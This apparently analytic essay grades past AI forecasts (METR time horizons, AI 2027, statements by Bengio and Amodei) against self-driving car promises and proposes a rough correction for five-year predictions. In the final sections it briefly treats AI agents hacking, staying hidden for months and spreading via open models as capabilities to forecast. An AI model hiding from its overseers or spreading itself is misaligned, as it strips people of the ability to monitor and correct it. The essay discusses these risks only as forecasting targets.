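Bengio told a conference in Montreal that in five years AI "will be at human level for programming tasks," according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. He based this on the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every seven months. METR released that figure in March 2025, so the five years end in 2030 at the earliest.

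The best models then had a horizon of about one hour. Five years of doubling every seven months would bring that to about 380 hours, or a little over two working months. On the same trend, agents would have reached 40 hours in spring 2028, but they reached it about 17 months sooner. Bengio's trend was therefore too slow, but human-level programming is a harder standard than a score on METR's tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the company's four-to-eight-hour research jobs without help.

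Anthropic's bolder forecast, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", which is an error of 20% to 40% for a five-year forecast.

### Self-driving cars

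The best-known failures come from an industry that also had impressive demonstrations and a great deal of money.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI, its self-driving partner, in 2022 |
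| General Motors, November 2017 | A robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its Cruise unit began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within a few years | A fleet of about 4,000 in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with a Tesla employee in each car |

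Brin's forecast came true after eight years instead of five, and then only in one metropolitan area. Progress was therefore at about 62% of the promised pace, close to the result of the first grading of *AI 2027*. The promises about scale were much further off. If Waymo meets its current target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it will reach that number almost ten years after first announcing it.

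Part of the delay came from having to show that the cars were safe. This takes far longer than testing a new model on a maths benchmark, which can be done in an afternoon. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars had covered about that distance in total by mid-2026. Companies started carrying passengers before they had such proof, but they had reason to expand slowly.

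### Why the two records differ

Forecasts for software, like those for machines, can set dates that are too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site marked the other four as missed, though none of them required a robot: Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

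The four forecasts that missed were about jobs or made very broad claims, while the correct one was about an exam. An exam tests a system under known conditions, but a job also requires employers to trust it. Naam finds the same gap in *AI 2027*, whose time horizon at 80% success is more than 110 times as long as what OpenAI and Google see in their own work. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, so Amodei's prediction looks more like it was a year or so early than wrong.

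Revenue is an exception to the pattern, since it measures use in the real economy and forecasters still underestimated it. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey expected three leading companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. Forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Spending on agents, and the access that comes with it, can therefore grow much faster than AI replaces workers.

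Selection distorts both records. AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. Only five of them have been settled, so the true success rate for such predictions could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Successful forecasts also become famous because they succeeded. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* won him a reputation for foresight, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* goes through its hits and its few misses. If a hundred people had written such essays and each had a 5% chance of being mostly right, about five would now seem to have unusual foresight.

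Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast general AI by 2027. It finds one clear error, the prediction that openly available models would fade. That error made the future look safer, since such models make it easier for agents to spread.

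### How far to correct a five-year forecast

One crude correction is to divide the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed, then multiply five years by the result.

| Record | Time taken ÷ time forecast | Five years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel on the 80% time horizon | 0.5 | 2.5 years |
| *AI 2027*, graded at 75% and 65% | 1.3 to 1.5 | 6.7 to 7.7 years |
| Brin on self-driving cars | 1.6 | 8 years |
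| Company leaders, as scored by Todd | 1 to 3 | 5 to 15 years |

Averaging these rows would make little sense, because the relevant row depends on what is being forecast. Breaking into a computer resembles a benchmark, since success is quick to check. Staying hidden for months is more like driving, because one bad mistake can end the run and testing whether an agent can last six months takes at least six months. This record therefore gives no reason to move a forecast for hacking ability later, but a forecast for long survival or physical machinery should probably move later by a third or more.

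Moving software forecasts earlier would also be a mistake, at least for people who have already switched to the faster trend. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he switched at the end of 2025, and Cotra's second guess shows how easily a further correction can overshoot.

Most of this evidence covers only a year or two, and an error that is small over that period can become very large over five years. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on an older forecast by Cotra, which got spending and the price of computing about right but assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the real rate was about 200%. The two assumptions differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 65 after five. The record therefore supports a wider range more clearly than a different central date. Allowing a factor of two in either direction,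 which covers most entries in the table, gives a range of two and a half to ten years around the five-year estimate.
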